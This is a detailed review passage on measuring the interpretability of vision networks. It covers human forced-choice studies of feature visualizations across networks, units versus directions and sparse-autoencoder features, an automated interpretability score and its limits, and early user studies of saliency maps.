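References raised scores by seven points, and each score had a margin of error of three or four points. The experiment could reliably detect a difference between two kinds of reference only if it was about five points or more. It could easily have missed that one method was 50% more helpful than another, so the equal scores are weak evidence that the methods are equally good.

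The size of the square also matters, because the original claim concerned fine distinctions, such as whether a unit responds to a whole face or only the snout. A square that hides the snout will often hide much of the face as well, and then knowing exactly what the unit responds to gives no advantage over knowing it roughly. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed size and shape limit how precisely the square can cover the part that matters. They also tested only 18 units of one network.

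A photograph with a blank square in it is not quite a natural image, so the network might have reacted to the square itself. To check this, the researchers compared the network's five most likely classes before and after covering, and found that they overlapped for 97.8 percent of the images. This criterion is lenient, and it concerns the network's final answer rather than the hidden units that people were asked about. Covering also tests only the removal of a feature, so nobody had to predict, for example, whether adding stripes to a photograph would activate the unit.

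The experiment therefore does not support the claim that synthetic images show causes better than photographs do, and the claim's defenders would have to provide evidence for it. The synthetic images may still contain information about causes that a finer test could detect.

### Later tests with other interventions

In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) repeated the covering task with 174 online participants and three other networks. They used units in the last layer, such as those for peacocks and obelisks. In a pilot with the original placement of the squares, people without references were right 83 percent of the time. The square that left the activation highest often lay on the background, so participants only had to pick the copy in which they could still see the object. For the main experiment,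 they moved that square onto a different object or another part of the same one.

In this harder version, pictures made by Olah and colleagues' method did not help significantly more than no pictures, but pictures made by Fel and colleagues' method did. The coefficients Fel and colleagues report imply that the older pictures raised the odds of a right answer by a factor of about 1.3, which would lift a score of 60 percent to about 66 percent. This is close to the gain in the 2021 experiment, so the two studies differ more in statistical significance than in the size of the benefit. *VITAL* (2025), which proposes another visualization method, also includes a user study with the covering task. The larger comparison of networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) returned to the task of choosing between two photographs.

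Colin and colleagues dropped the choice between two options and asked people where in a new photograph a feature would be active, as Colin, Oliver and Serre's study did. Participants clicked on the spot, and a program scored the click against a map of the feature's activity, made by hiding many random parts of the photograph and recording how the activation changed. Hiding many parts avoids the problem of a single square. The median scores for six networks were between 71 and 86, on a scale where chance is 50. But every participant saw the synthetic image together with nine natural exemplars and their maps, so we can't tell from the scores how much the synthetic image contributed.

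Other studies change the network or its input without asking people to predict the effect. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, manipulate features inside a model to test hypotheses about its behaviour. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) constructs images from a hypothesized concept and checks whether the neuron's activation changes as expected under the hypothesis. Such tests can expose a wrong interpretation, whether it came from a misread visualization or another source, but they do not measure how often visualizations mislead people.

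## The same test on larger, newer and differently trained networks

Almost all of the scores so far come from InceptionV1. Researchers also tuned feature visualization mainly on that network, so people might do better or worse on others. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated the forced-choice task on nine networks. In this task, people pick the photograph that activates a unit more strongly.

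They had two reasons to expect people to find the larger networks easier. Networks that learn from more data make decisions more like people's, so they might also rely on patterns people recognize. And a network with more units might have less need to pack several unrelated patterns into one unit.

### Nine networks and 767 units

The smallest network was InceptionV1, with 6.8 million adjustable weights, and the largest was ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network from 2022 with 89 million. The set allows several comparisons:

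| What differs | Networks |
|---|---|
| Width and depth | InceptionV1, ResNet-50, WideResNet-50, DenseNet-201 |
| Transformer or convolutions | ViT-B, ConvNeXt-B |
| Training data: ImageNet or 400 million image-text pairs | ResNet-50 and Clip ResNet-50; ViT-B and Clip ViT-B |
| Standard or adversarially robust training | ResNet-50 and Robust ResNet-50 |

Adversarially robust training teaches a network to withstand small changes to an image that would fool an ordinary classifier. The networks used to compare training data also differ in their training task. The Clip networks learned to match images with captions, while the others learned to assign ImageNet labels, so any difference between them could come from the data or the task.

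For each network, the researchers drew 84 units by picking a layer at random and then a unit within it. Drawing from all units at once would have favoured the later layers of convolutional networks, which contain the most units. A network's score is therefore an average over its layers, which may differ from the average over all its units. The paper's total of 767 units is slightly more than nine times 84, probably because the later experiments with harder queries used a somewhat different set.

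The participants were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, and the display and feedback were essentially the same as in Borowski and colleagues' first experiment. For each network and type of reference, 63 people who passed the quality checks answered 40 trials each, so 30 people judged every unit. The photographs came from ImageNet's training set. It is much larger than the validation set, so the queries could be even more extreme than in the laboratory. The researchers prepared 20 trials per unit, used the top 180 photographs as references and took the strongly activating queries from the next 20, which are in the top 0.02 percent.

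The researchers collected 133,310 responses and kept 76,000. They dropped about 8 percent of the total only because the worker had already taken part, and another 35 percent because the worker failed at least one check, such as by missing easy trials or finishing implausibly fast. The scores therefore come from fairly careful workers.

### Making the synthetic images comparable

A fair comparison needs synthetic images that are about equally good for each network, and the usual method does not guarantee this. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found that the best number of optimization steps and the best weight for the diversity term, which pushes the images in a batch to differ, depended heavily on the network and the layer. Sometimes they differed even between units in the same layer. Settings chosen for InceptionV1 would have put other networks at a disadvantage.

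They replaced the fixed number of steps with a stopping rule. The computer takes at least 2,500 steps, tracks the average size of the gradient over a sliding window, and stops when that average no longer falls. The rule is the same for every unit, but there is no evidence that it stops at the picture most useful to a person.

The diversity weight had to be set unit by unit:

1. The computer records the strongest activation that any photograph in the dataset produces.
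2. It makes images without the diversity term and checks that they activate the unit more strongly than that.
3. It adds the diversity term with a weight of 1 and multiplies the weight by ten until the images fall below the strongest photograph.
4. It narrows down the weight in six further steps, halving the interval each time, and keeps the largest weight at which the images still match or beat the strongest photograph.

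Each synthetic image therefore activates its unit at least as strongly as any photograph does, and the images are as varied as that condition allows. Generating one batch took between 2 and 90 minutes on a graphics card.

The procedure equalizes activation, which may not equalize how easily a person can read the images. The researchers judged by eye which settings were best, and they say they could not revisit every choice in the recipe, most of which other researchers had made for InceptionV1. They made no synthetic images for the two transformers, so comparisons of synthetic images cover seven networks. The one published method for transformers adds large amounts of noise at each step, which they regarded as close to a random search for activating images, and without the noise the images became unintelligible.

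### Scores across the networks

With natural exemplars, people were right about 80 percent of the time for every network. After the correction for guessing, this means they knew the answer in about 60 percent of trials. Most differences between networks were not significant once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. ConvNeXt-B and the transformer ViT-B, the newest designs, scored below InceptionV1.

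Networks that classify ImageNet more accurately did not get higher scores. Accuracy ranged from about 60 to 85 percent, while scores with natural exemplars varied much less and showed no trend. Scores with synthetic images fell somewhat as accuracy rose. That decline may be due as much to the recipe for making the images as to the networks, since the more accurate networks are also the least like InceptionV1. Networks whose decisions more closely resemble people's did not score higher either, which counts against one of the two reasons for expecting an improvement.

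On their project page, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel write that InceptionV1 is "still more interpretable than eight state-of-the-art vision models". Their statistics support a weaker conclusion, that no newer network was clearly better. They planned the study to detect differences of about ten percentage points, which they considered the smallest that would matter in practice, so it could easily have missed a gain of three or four. The range of network sizes was also modest. ConvNeXt-B has 13 times as many weights as InceptionV1, but a vision transformer with 22 billion weights, about 250 times as many as ConvNeXt-B, already existed. They could not test it because its weights were not public, but they thought it unlikely to change the overall result.

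Small differences between networks also depend on how easy each network's trials are without a useful explanation. Colin and colleagues ran the control trials of *Capability ≠ Interpretability* on two of these networks. Without useful references, the scores were 60.0 percent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for a ViT-B. ResNet-50 had the higher original score, about 83 percent to 80. Measured from these baselines, the ViT-B is ahead, by roughly 26 points to 23. The gaps are too small to give much confidence in either order, but the baselines show that raw scores are a poor basis for ranking networks.

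#### Natural and synthetic references

Natural exemplars helped people more than synthetic images did for all seven networks on which people saw both. This extends the main result of Borowski and colleagues beyond InceptionV1, although the two studies are not fully independent because Brendel and Zimmermann worked on both.

Robust training changed people's performance only with the synthetic images. A robust network has fewer of the noise patterns that gradient ascent tends to find in an ordinary one. As other researchers had predicted, people did substantially better with the synthetic images of Robust ResNet-50 than with those of the standard ResNet-50. They also did better with them than with those of every other network except InceptionV1, for which researchers had tuned the visualization method. Even so, the robust network's natural exemplars helped people far more than its synthetic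 images did.

Participants also rated their confidence. With natural exemplars, confident answers were more often right for almost every network. With synthetic images this held for two networks at most, so participants generally could not tell when a synthetic image had led them to the right answer.

Units that people understood well from photographs were not always easy to understand from synthetic images. The scores for the two kinds of image were moderately correlated for a few networks and showed no general relationship across the rest.

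### Less extreme queries

The main experiment again used the easiest possible queries. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel then made the task harder for ResNet-50 and Clip ResNet-50 by choosing queries with less extreme activations, while keeping the references the same. The strongly activating query came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations at the medium level, the 95th at the hard level and the 85th at the very hard level. The weakly activating query moved up from the bottom in the same way.

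A photograph at the 99th percentile activates the unit more strongly than 99 out of 100 others. But about 12,800 photographs in the training set activate it more strongly still, whereas the easy queries had fewer than 200 above them. This change made scores fall steeply with natural exemplars and brought them close to chance with synthetic images. Scores with natural exemplars kept falling at the two harder levels, where the researchers did not test synthetic images.

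Scores fell for almost every unit, but the size of the drop had little to do with the unit's score on the easy version of the task, so a unit on which nearly everyone had succeeded could still become hard to interpret. The Monarch unit that Gale and colleagues examined suggests how this can happen. The photographs that activate it most strongly show one thing, and those that activate it slightly less strongly show many others.

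The harder task would be unfair if a unit had a separate cluster of very strong activations, because the references would then come from that cluster and the queries from elsewhere. The researchers checked 15 units and found that their activations had a single peak that tapered off smoothly. But those units came from InceptionV1, and the harder task used two other networks. A smooth distribution also does not show that photographs at different activation levels have the same content. If their content differs, the references explain the unit incompletely, a defect that would matter to anyone who wanted to use the explanation on ordinary photographs.

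It is also unclear how far the result applies to InceptionV1, the network on which the synthetic images work best, because the researchers did not run the harder versions of the test on it. On the two networks where they did, the synthetic images helped people identify photographs from the extreme end of the ranking but hardly helped with any others.

### What might predict a unit's score

Since networks scored so similarly, the researchers looked for the causes of the much larger differences between units. The depth of a unit's layer predicted little about its score in most networks, but in Clip ResNet-50 and Clip ViT-B, later layers scored much higher than earlier ones. This relationship was much weaker when the same architectures were trained on ImageNet. Training on a very large set of images and captions may therefore make later layers easier to understand and early ones harder, which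 an average over the whole network would hide.

They also tested whether a unit's activation pattern predicts how easy it is to understand. A unit might be easier if its activation is concentrated in one part of the photograph, so they measured the local contrast in a channel's grid of activations. The rank correlation between this contrast and people's scores was between −0.24 and 0.14, depending on the network. A unit that responds rarely might also be easier, because it would detect something specific. They measured rarity by the share of positions at which the unit was inactive and by the share of photographs in which it was inactive everywhere. Neither measure predicted the scores to any useful degree.

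To help others look for better predictors, the researchers released their data as *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). It contains each choice with its confidence rating and response time, the query photographs, and the references that participants saw. Responses that failed the quality checks are in a separate file. The first public version had about 120,000 responses, of which 69,000 passed, somewhat fewer than in the final paper. Testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units in the same way would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about 25,000 dollars, so the researchers hoped that others would use the data to build automatic substitutes for human raters. *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* later used the data to check its automated score, which reproduces the human ranking of the nine networks.

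### Is a single unit the right thing to explain?

All of these scores depend on the assumption that a single unit is the thing to explain. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel acknowledge this. They see some support for the assumption in people's better-than-chance performance, but say that this result cannot rule out other ways a network might store information.

Neuroscientists have long had a similar argument about brains. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes recordings from the human medial temporal lobe that found neurons that fired for one particular person, such as the actress Jennifer Aniston. The opposing view is that a whole population of neurons carries the information and no single neuron means much.

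In artificial networks, the main reason to doubt single units is superposition, the idea that a layer represents more patterns than it has units. Suppose a layer with two units represents fur, wheels and stripes. It could activate only the first unit for fur, only the second for wheels, and both equally for stripes. The pair of activations then identifies each pattern, provided that fur and wheels rarely appear together. But the first unit responds to both fur and stripes, and the second to both wheels and stripes, so an image that maximizes either unit may mix its two patterns or show only one of them.

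Stripes in this example correspond to a direction, which is a weighted combination of units:

a_d(x) = d₁a₁(x) + d₂a₂(x) + … + dₚaₚ(x)

Here a₁ to aₚ are the activations of the layer's p units for the image x, and the weights d₁ to dₚ define the direction. A single unit is the special case where one weight is 1 and the others are 0. Researchers can rank photographs by a_d(x), or optimize an image to raise it, just as they would for a unit. But a layer has infinitely many directions, so they need a method for choosing among them.

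#### People's scores for units and directions

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, compared units and directions with the forced-choice task. They started from the 80 or so ResNet-50 units in the nine-network study. For each unit, they took the 300 photographs that activated it most and recorded the activations of its whole layer. They then used CRAFT, a method that some of them had helped develop, to approximate these activations as

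A ≈ Z Dᵀ, with no negative numbers in Z or D

Each row of A holds the layer's activations for one input. The ten columns of D are directions, and Z records how strongly each input expresses each direction. The researchers kept the direction that was most often the strongest across the 300 photographs and compared its natural exemplars with those of the original unit.

Participants in the first experiment could still answer by ruling out the query that showed the same kind of object as the weakly activating references. The second experiment therefore took the weakly activating references from the same or closely related ImageNet categories as the strongly activating ones. The third repeated this on VGG16, an older convolutional network. In all, 481 people took part, and the analysis covers the 392 who passed the checks.

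| Experiment | Units | Directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original task | 78.8 ± 1.5% | 83.5 ± 1.4% |
| ResNet-50, matched categories | 76.2 ± 1.6% | 85.1 ± 1.4% |
| VGG16, matched categories | 77.1 ± 1.6% | 81.5 ± 1.5% |

The margins are 95 percent confidence intervals. The score of 78.8 percent for units is a little below the figure of about 83 percent in the nine-network study, so a separate group has approximately replicated that result, though only for natural exemplars. Directions beat units in all three experiments. With matched categories on ResNet-50, the scores corrected for guessing correspond to knowing 52 percent of the answers for units and 70 percent for directions. The advantage grew in deeper layers, where the scores for directions rose and those for units did not rise significantly.

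The choice between units and directions also changed the comparison of the two networks. With units, ResNet-50 and VGG16 did not differ significantly, but with directions ResNet-50 was ahead. Colin and colleagues explain this by how evenly a direction spreads its weight over the units of a layer, which they measured with

H(d) = (√p − ‖d‖₁ / ‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1)

where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the weights and ‖d‖₂ the square root of the sum of their squares. H is 1 if the direction is a single unit and 0 if it uses all p units equally. It averaged 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.45 for VGG16. That is consistent with more superposition in ResNet-50, so judging it by its units would underrate it. The comparison of nine networks might hide differences of the same kind.

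People could have scored higher on CRAFT's directions even if those directions had no special role in the network. CRAFT groups photographs by shared patterns of activation, and photographs grouped this way will usually look more alike than the top photographs of a unit that mixes several patterns. To address this, the researchers used gradients to estimate how sensitive the network's class scores were to each direction and each unit. By this estimate, the directions were about as important as the units in ResNet-50 and slightly more important in VGG16. The researchers did not change a direction and measure the effect. They also tested only the most common of the ten directions for each unit, and they say that their control for categories worked only in part.

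In *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion for AlexNet using principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. The most important components accounted for more of the network's behaviour than the most important units, and participants in a user study found the components significantly easier to interpret. Because two such different methods both beat single units, the advantage probably does not depend on the details of CRAFT.

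Neither result shows that feature visualizations work better for directions than for units. Colin and colleagues used only natural exemplars in their experiments. Superposition gives a reason to expect cleaner synthetic images for directions too, but none of these studies compared people's predictions from synthetic images for directions with their predictions from synthetic images for units.

#### Sparse-autoencoder features

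Sparse autoencoders, which learn large sets of mostly inactive features, have become the most common way to find directions. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* reports the largest human test of these features in image networks, covering six vision transformers. Colin and colleagues chose sparse-autoencoder features because units are often polysemantic. They did not test units for comparison, so their experiment does not measure how much the autoencoders helped.

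It does allow a second look at whether better networks are easier to understand. In one task, participants clicked on the place in a photograph where a feature was active. In a separate task, participants described features in words. Different people's descriptions agreed more for a network with ordinary supervised training than for four networks of the same size with broader, general-purpose training. Accuracy on ImageNet did not significantly predict any of the scores, which matches the result for nine networks. But with only six networks, a correlation had to be very strong to be significant, and the estimates all pointed towards lower scores for more accurate networks.

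Unlike in the nine-network study, concentrated activation predicted how well people did. The networks whose features were active in small regions had the highest scores for locating features (a rank correlation of 0.91) and for describing them. The two results could both be right, because this one compares averages for six networks, while the nine-network study compares single units within a network.

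Sparse-autoencoder features also have the weakness that they depend partly on the random numbers at the start of the autoencoder's training, whereas a unit is a fixed part of the network. When Colin and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on each network, 50 to 84 percent of the original features had a close counterpart in the new set. Restricting the analysis to these stable features changed the networks' scores for locating features by at most about three points, so the unstable features were not much harder for people to understand. Those features may still be a poor guide to how the network divides up its information.

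Participants' confidence was again a poor guide to accuracy. They were most confident when describing the features of DINOv2, a network trained without labels, even though those features were the hardest to locate and participants agreed least about what they showed.

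## Automated scores in place of human raters

The nine-network study needed at least 63 screened participants per network to cover just 84 units of each. It cost at least $12,000, or about $16 per unit. The project page of *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* puts the cost of testing every unit of 835 networks this way at about a billion dollars.

Part of that cost comes from asking 30 people about each unit. In a pilot for *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues found that testing more features gives a more stable average for a network than asking more people about each feature. They covered about 6,000 features in six networks with 377 usable participants. But this design gives little information about any single feature, and researchers studying particular units need a score for each one.

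### A first similarity index

Because the forced-choice task comes down to judging which photograph looks more like the references, a program that measures how alike two images look might be able to replace the participant. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, proposed an index based on this idea:

II(u) = average of sim(xⱼ, xₖ) over the five photographs x₁ to x₅ that activate unit u most

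They tried three versions of sim. One compares the average colours of two photographs, and another checks whether they have the same category label. The third, LPIPS, compares how the layers of an image classifier respond to them.

To check LPIPS against people, Klindt and colleagues had a program do the forced-choice task by picking the query closest to any of the unit's nine top photographs. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, its agreement with the human participants' choices for ResNet-50 reached 0.71 in the early layers and was weaker in later ones. Klindt and colleagues therefore restricted their other analyses to an early layer, in a ResNet-50 trained on a small dataset with ten classes.

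In that layer, directions found by grouping similar activation patterns scored higher than single units. The advantage was largest when the program compared colours and smallest when it compared category labels, so its size depends on which kind of similarity the researcher measures.

### The machine interpretability score

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, turned the whole forced-choice trial into a formula. E⁺ stands for the nine strongly activating references, E⁻ for the nine weakly activating ones, and q⁺ and q⁻ for the strongly and weakly activating queries. The program works through each trial as follows:

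1. It measures the similarity f(q, e) between each query q and each reference e.
2. For each query, it averages the similarities to each set of references: s(q, E) = average of f(q, e) over all e in E.
3. It subtracts one average from the other: Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻). A high value means that the query looks more like the strongly activating references.
4. It turns the difference between the two queries into the probability of a correct answer:

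p = σ(α · [Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)]), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The machine interpretability score is the average of p over 20 trials with different queries. If both queries resemble the references equally, p is 0.5, as it would be for a participant who guesses.

For f, the researchers chose DreamSim, a similarity measure that combines several vision networks and was adjusted to match people's judgements of which images look alike. The only number left to set is α, which controls how quickly p rises with the difference. They fitted it on 5 percent of the units that people had judged, so there was little room to tailor the score to the human data.

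The paper gives α as 0.16, which doesn't fit the formula as printed. DreamSim's similarities lie between −1 and 1, so the difference between the queries can be at most 4, and p could not exceed 0.66. Yet some units score 0.99. The researchers probably divided by 0.16 instead of multiplying. Suppose the strongly activating query has an average similarity of 0.60 to the positive references and 0.25 to the negative ones, and the other query has 0.30 and 0.40. Subtracting the negative similarity from the positive gives 0.35 for the first query and −0.10 for the second, a difference of 0.45. Dividing that by 0.16 gives a probability of about 94 percent.

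Klindt and colleagues had found that their program often picked the right photograph in nearly every trial, so they could not tell good units from very good ones. A probability partly avoids this problem because it also reflects how clear each choice was.

### Agreement with people

Zimmermann and colleagues compared the score with the human answers from the nine-network study, using natural exemplars as references. They did the same with two older similarity measures, LPIPS and DISTS. The table shows each version's correlation with people's scores, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

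| Similarity measure | Single units | Network averages |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| DISTS | 0.7 | 0.99 |
| DreamSim | 0.8 | 0.98 |

The correlation of 0.8 for single units is about as high as these data allow. Each human score is based on about 30 answers and would be somewhat different if other people had answered. The researchers simulated this variation and estimated that it limits the correlation to about 0.82, so a better similarity measure would be hard to detect without more human answers. The automated score can still be wrong about particular units, and the paper shows four that it overrates and four that it underrates.

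The agreement on network averages is less impressive than it looks. LPIPS does about as well there as DreamSim, although it is much worse at predicting scores for single units. The comparison also has 14 points instead of nine because people judged two of the networks in several settings, including the harder versions of the task. Harder queries lower scores far more than switching networks does, so much of the correlation probably comes from differences in trial difficulty.

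A stricter test used units that nobody had judged. For InceptionV1 and ResNet-50, the researchers picked the 42 untested units with the highest machine scores, which averaged 0.99, and the 42 with the lowest, which averaged 0.63 and 0.59 respectively. They then repeated the human experiment on these units with 236 online participants. People did best on the high-scoring units, worst on the low-scoring ones, and in between on the random units from the earlier study. The correlation between machine scores and human performance was 0.85, though choosing units from the two extremes tends to raise it. The result is good evidence that the score predicts people's performance on this task, including on new units. It is not evidence from a causal intervention, as the researchers describe it, because they changed nothing in the networks.

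There is less evidence for the score on synthetic images. With feature visualizations as references and the same settings, the score again correlated strongly with people's results (0.95), but the researchers report this only for network averages. Since even LPIPS does well on averages, this result doesn't show that the score can identify which feature visualizations help people.

### Scores for 835 networks

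Scoring a whole network takes less than an hour on one graphics card, and most of that time is spent running the photographs through the network. Zimmermann and colleagues scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, almost all from a public library of vision models.

The networks' averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with InceptionV1 the highest. The best units scored about 0.95 in every network, so the averages differed mainly because of the worst units. In the networks with the most varied scores, a separate group of units scored just above 0.5, which means their top photographs had almost nothing visible in common. When the researchers repeated the comparison with queries from the 2nd and 98th percentiles of each unit's activations, InceptionV1 still scored higher than the other eight networks from the human study.

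More accurate classifiers tended to have lower automated scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. Human scores with natural exemplars had shown no such trend, but they covered only nine networks. Accuracy and automated score are only loosely related. A variant of ResNet-50 classifies 81 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly and scores 0.901, while InceptionV1 classifies 69 percent correctly and scores 0.908.

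Linear layers scored slightly higher than convolutional layers, which scored slightly higher than layers that only rescale the previous layer's outputs. Scores started high in a network's first layers, dropped over the first fifth of its depth, rose steadily and dropped again in the last tenth. Wider layers also scored higher, as superposition would predict. The paper's main figure plots averages of many layers, which makes both relationships look stronger than they are. For convolutional and linear layers, it gives correlations of 0.85 with depth and 0.94 with width, but across individual layers the correlations are only about 0.4 and 0.25. Width and depth may also be related, and the researchers did not separate their effects.

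They also followed one ResNet-50 through 100 rounds of training. Its average score jumped to about 0.93 in the first round, mostly because the later layers improved, and then declined as the network became more accurate. The researchers suspect that networks first learn simple detectors, such as one for blue, which helps recognize fish, and later replace them with more complex ones that are harder for people to understand. Their example photographs fit this explanation, but they did not test it further.

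### Scores for sparse-autoencoder features

Zimmermann and colleagues also used the score to check whether sparse autoencoders make a layer easier to understand. In one layer of InceptionV1, where the units already averaged 0.91, the autoencoders did not clearly help. In a layer of ResNet-50 whose units averaged 0.854, the best autoencoder reached 0.922, with ten times as many features as the layer has units.

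A similar measure gives autoencoders a much larger advantage. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduced the MonoSemanticity score, which covers a whole dataset instead of a unit's top photographs:

MS = Σ rₙₘ sₙₘ / Σ rₙₘ, summed over all pairs of different images n and m

Here sₙₘ is the similarity of two images according to a separate network, and rₙₘ is the product of the unit's activations for them, each rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The formula above follows the paper's text, which describes a weighted average. The paper's printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead, which would give almost any rarely active unit a score near zero. In several layers of a CLIP network, the best original unit scored 0.01, while the best feature of the largest autoencoders scored 1.00.

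This comparison favours the autoencoders in two ways. The largest autoencoder had 64 times as many features as the layer had units, so its best feature came from a much larger set. Also, a feature active on only a few nearly identical photographs will score close to 1, even if it doesn't help anyone understand the network.

In one study, 71 people looked at two sets of images and chose the one more focused on a single thing. They agreed with the score in 79.0 percent of cases, and in 93.5 percent when the two scores were furthest apart. When the scores differed by less than 0.1, agreement was only 55.7 percent, close to chance. The study shows that the score reflects the uniformity people see, but the participants did not have to predict what would activate a feature.

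Automated measures do not always agree. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* compared the MonoSemanticity score with several others, including one in which a language model describes a feature and a model then predicts the feature's activations from the description. These two measures were at most moderately correlated, so researchers might prefer a different autoencoder depending on which one they use.

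Some researchers now have a language model rate the images directly. In a pilot for *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), GPT-5.4 rated from 1 to 4 how clearly four synthetic images per unit shared a concept. The average was 2.24 for 100 random units and substantially higher for 100 sparse-autoencoder features. These ratings measure how clear the images look, but Borowski and colleagues' experiments with human participants had shown that images can be useful without seeming intuitive.

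Colin and colleagues had people interpret the features and automated only the scoring. A model that compares text with images measured how well each participant's description of a feature fitted the photographs. This avoids assuming that the units a program has trouble interpreting are also the ones that confuse people, but it still requires participants.

### What the score inherits from the task

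The machine score has the same weaknesses as the human test. For each unit, it uses only the 200 strongest and 200 weakest photographs, which together make up about 0.03 percent of ImageNet's training set. A unit like the Monarch unit that Gale and colleagues examined would therefore probably score very well.

A program can also answer by exclusion. The difference between the two queries can be rearranged as

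Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻) = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁺)] + [s(q⁻, E⁻) − s(q⁺, E⁻)]

The second bracket doesn't involve the strongly activating references, so a unit whose weakly activating photographs all look alike can score well above 0.5 even if its strongly activating photographs have nothing in common. In Colin and colleagues' control trials, people's baselines for two networks differed by about six points, more than half of the eleven-point range across the 835 networks. If the program's baselines vary as much, some of the ranking may reflect exclusion. Researchers could easily check this by scoring every network with uninformative references too. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found a similar problem in the evaluation of language models, using stored tests of explanations for 500 features. A rule that ignored the explanation and only checked whether the middle word fragment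 was marked reached an accuracy of 0.979 on reconstructed markings, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had done the scoring.

The score also rises when photographs look alike, whatever the reason. The ResNet-50 scored above chance even before training, apparently because many of its units respond to colour. The score correctly reflects that such units are easy to predict, but this doesn't help explain how the network recognizes objects. A unit that responds to wheels on bicycles, trains and toys may score poorly if the similarity measure gives more weight to the rest of each scene, even though a person might notice the wheels.

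### Optimizing the score

Zimmermann and colleagues hope that researchers will eventually train networks to score well, but they leave to future work the version of the score this would require, one that gradients can pass through. Optimizing a related score is already possible. *This Looks Better than That* (2024) describes a search over training settings for networks that classify images by comparing them with learned examples, called prototypes. A search that maximized both accuracy and a score for prototype quality found a network with 86.2 percent accuracy and a prototype score of 81.4. A search for accuracy alone found one with 86.4 percent and 67.6. Interpretability therefore seemed to improve with almost no loss of accuracy, but the improvement is in the same score that the search maximized, which doesn't show that people understand the network better.

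In their impact statement, Zimmermann and colleagues warn that optimization could produce networks that score very well on the metric while their decisions remain obscure, which would be a safety risk if people mistook a high score for trustworthiness. Their training experiment suggests one way this could happen. The average score was highest after the first of 100 rounds, when the network was still a poor classifier, so training for the score might just preserve colour detectors. A network could also learn units whose top 200 photographs match neatly while the rest of their behaviour stays mixed, because the score doesn't measure the rest.

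The score's correlation of 0.8 with human results was measured on networks not optimized for the score. Optimization would favour units that the score overrates, so the correlation could fall even if the scoring method stayed the same. Anyone who trains networks on the score would have to keep testing new units on people, as Zimmermann and colleagues did for InceptionV1 and ResNet-50.

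## User studies of saliency maps and concept explanations

Most people who deal with an image classifier care about its decisions rather than its units. A doctor wants to know why it found arthritis in an X-ray, and an engineer wants to know whether it will fail in another hospital. Researchers have also tested explanations of such decisions on people, using tasks closer to practical use than choosing which of two photographs activates a unit more strongly.

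### Two kinds of explanation and three tasks

A saliency map is a picture that marks which parts of one image mattered for one decision. If a network labels a photograph "train", the map might show red marks along the rails, which suggests that the network recognizes trains partly by their tracks. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, the 2013 paper that applied activation maximization to convolutional classifiers, also described the simplest way to make such a map:

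M(x) = |∂F(x)/∂x|

Here F(x) is the classifier's score for the label, and M(x) has one value per pixel. Activation maximization uses the same kind of gradient to change an image, while a saliency map just displays it. The raw gradient is noisy, so a method called SmoothGrad averages it over N copies of the image, each with random noise nₖ added:

M(x) = (1/N) · Σ ∂F(x + nₖ)/∂x

Another popular method, GradCAM, works from the last convolutional layer and produces a coarse heatmap.

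A concept explanation describes a decision in terms of recurring parts or properties that people can name. With TCAV, which Been Kim and colleagues published in 2018, a user can ask whether the label "zebra" depends on stripes. The user collects pictures of stripes and some random pictures, and a program finds the direction v that separates the two sets in a layer's activations. For each zebra photograph x, it then calculates

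S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

where a(x) stands for the layer's activations and h for the zebra score that the rest of the network computes from them. S(x) is positive if moving the activations slightly towards stripes raises the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which this happens. The direction plays the same role as the directions that researchers have compared with single units, except that the user chooses what it should mean.

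Researchers have asked people to use saliency maps and concept explanations to predict a classifier's output, to judge whether the output is right, or to find a flaw in the classifier.

### Predicting the output

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants could study 12 similar images labelled with the network's successes and mistakes. Half the participants also saw saliency maps for those 12 images. Participants who saw the maps were right 60.7 percent of the time, compared with 55.1 percent for the others (p = 0.045).

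Both scores are worse than they look, because a participant who always answered "yes" would have scored 71 percent. The network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, sometimes wrongly. In 67.3 percent of their answers, participants assumed that the network was right, although it was right about only 42.9 percent of the photographs. As a result, they predicted 79.4 percent of its correct detections but only 46.9 percent of its false alarms and 36.7 percent of its misses.

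The paper's conclusion gives higher figures for the mistakes, 49.2 and 43.8 percent. These are consistent with the overall scores if they cover only the people who saw maps. In that case, nearly all the benefit of the maps was on the mistakes, and mostly on the misses, though Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that their design doesn't support conclusions about individual kinds of outcome.

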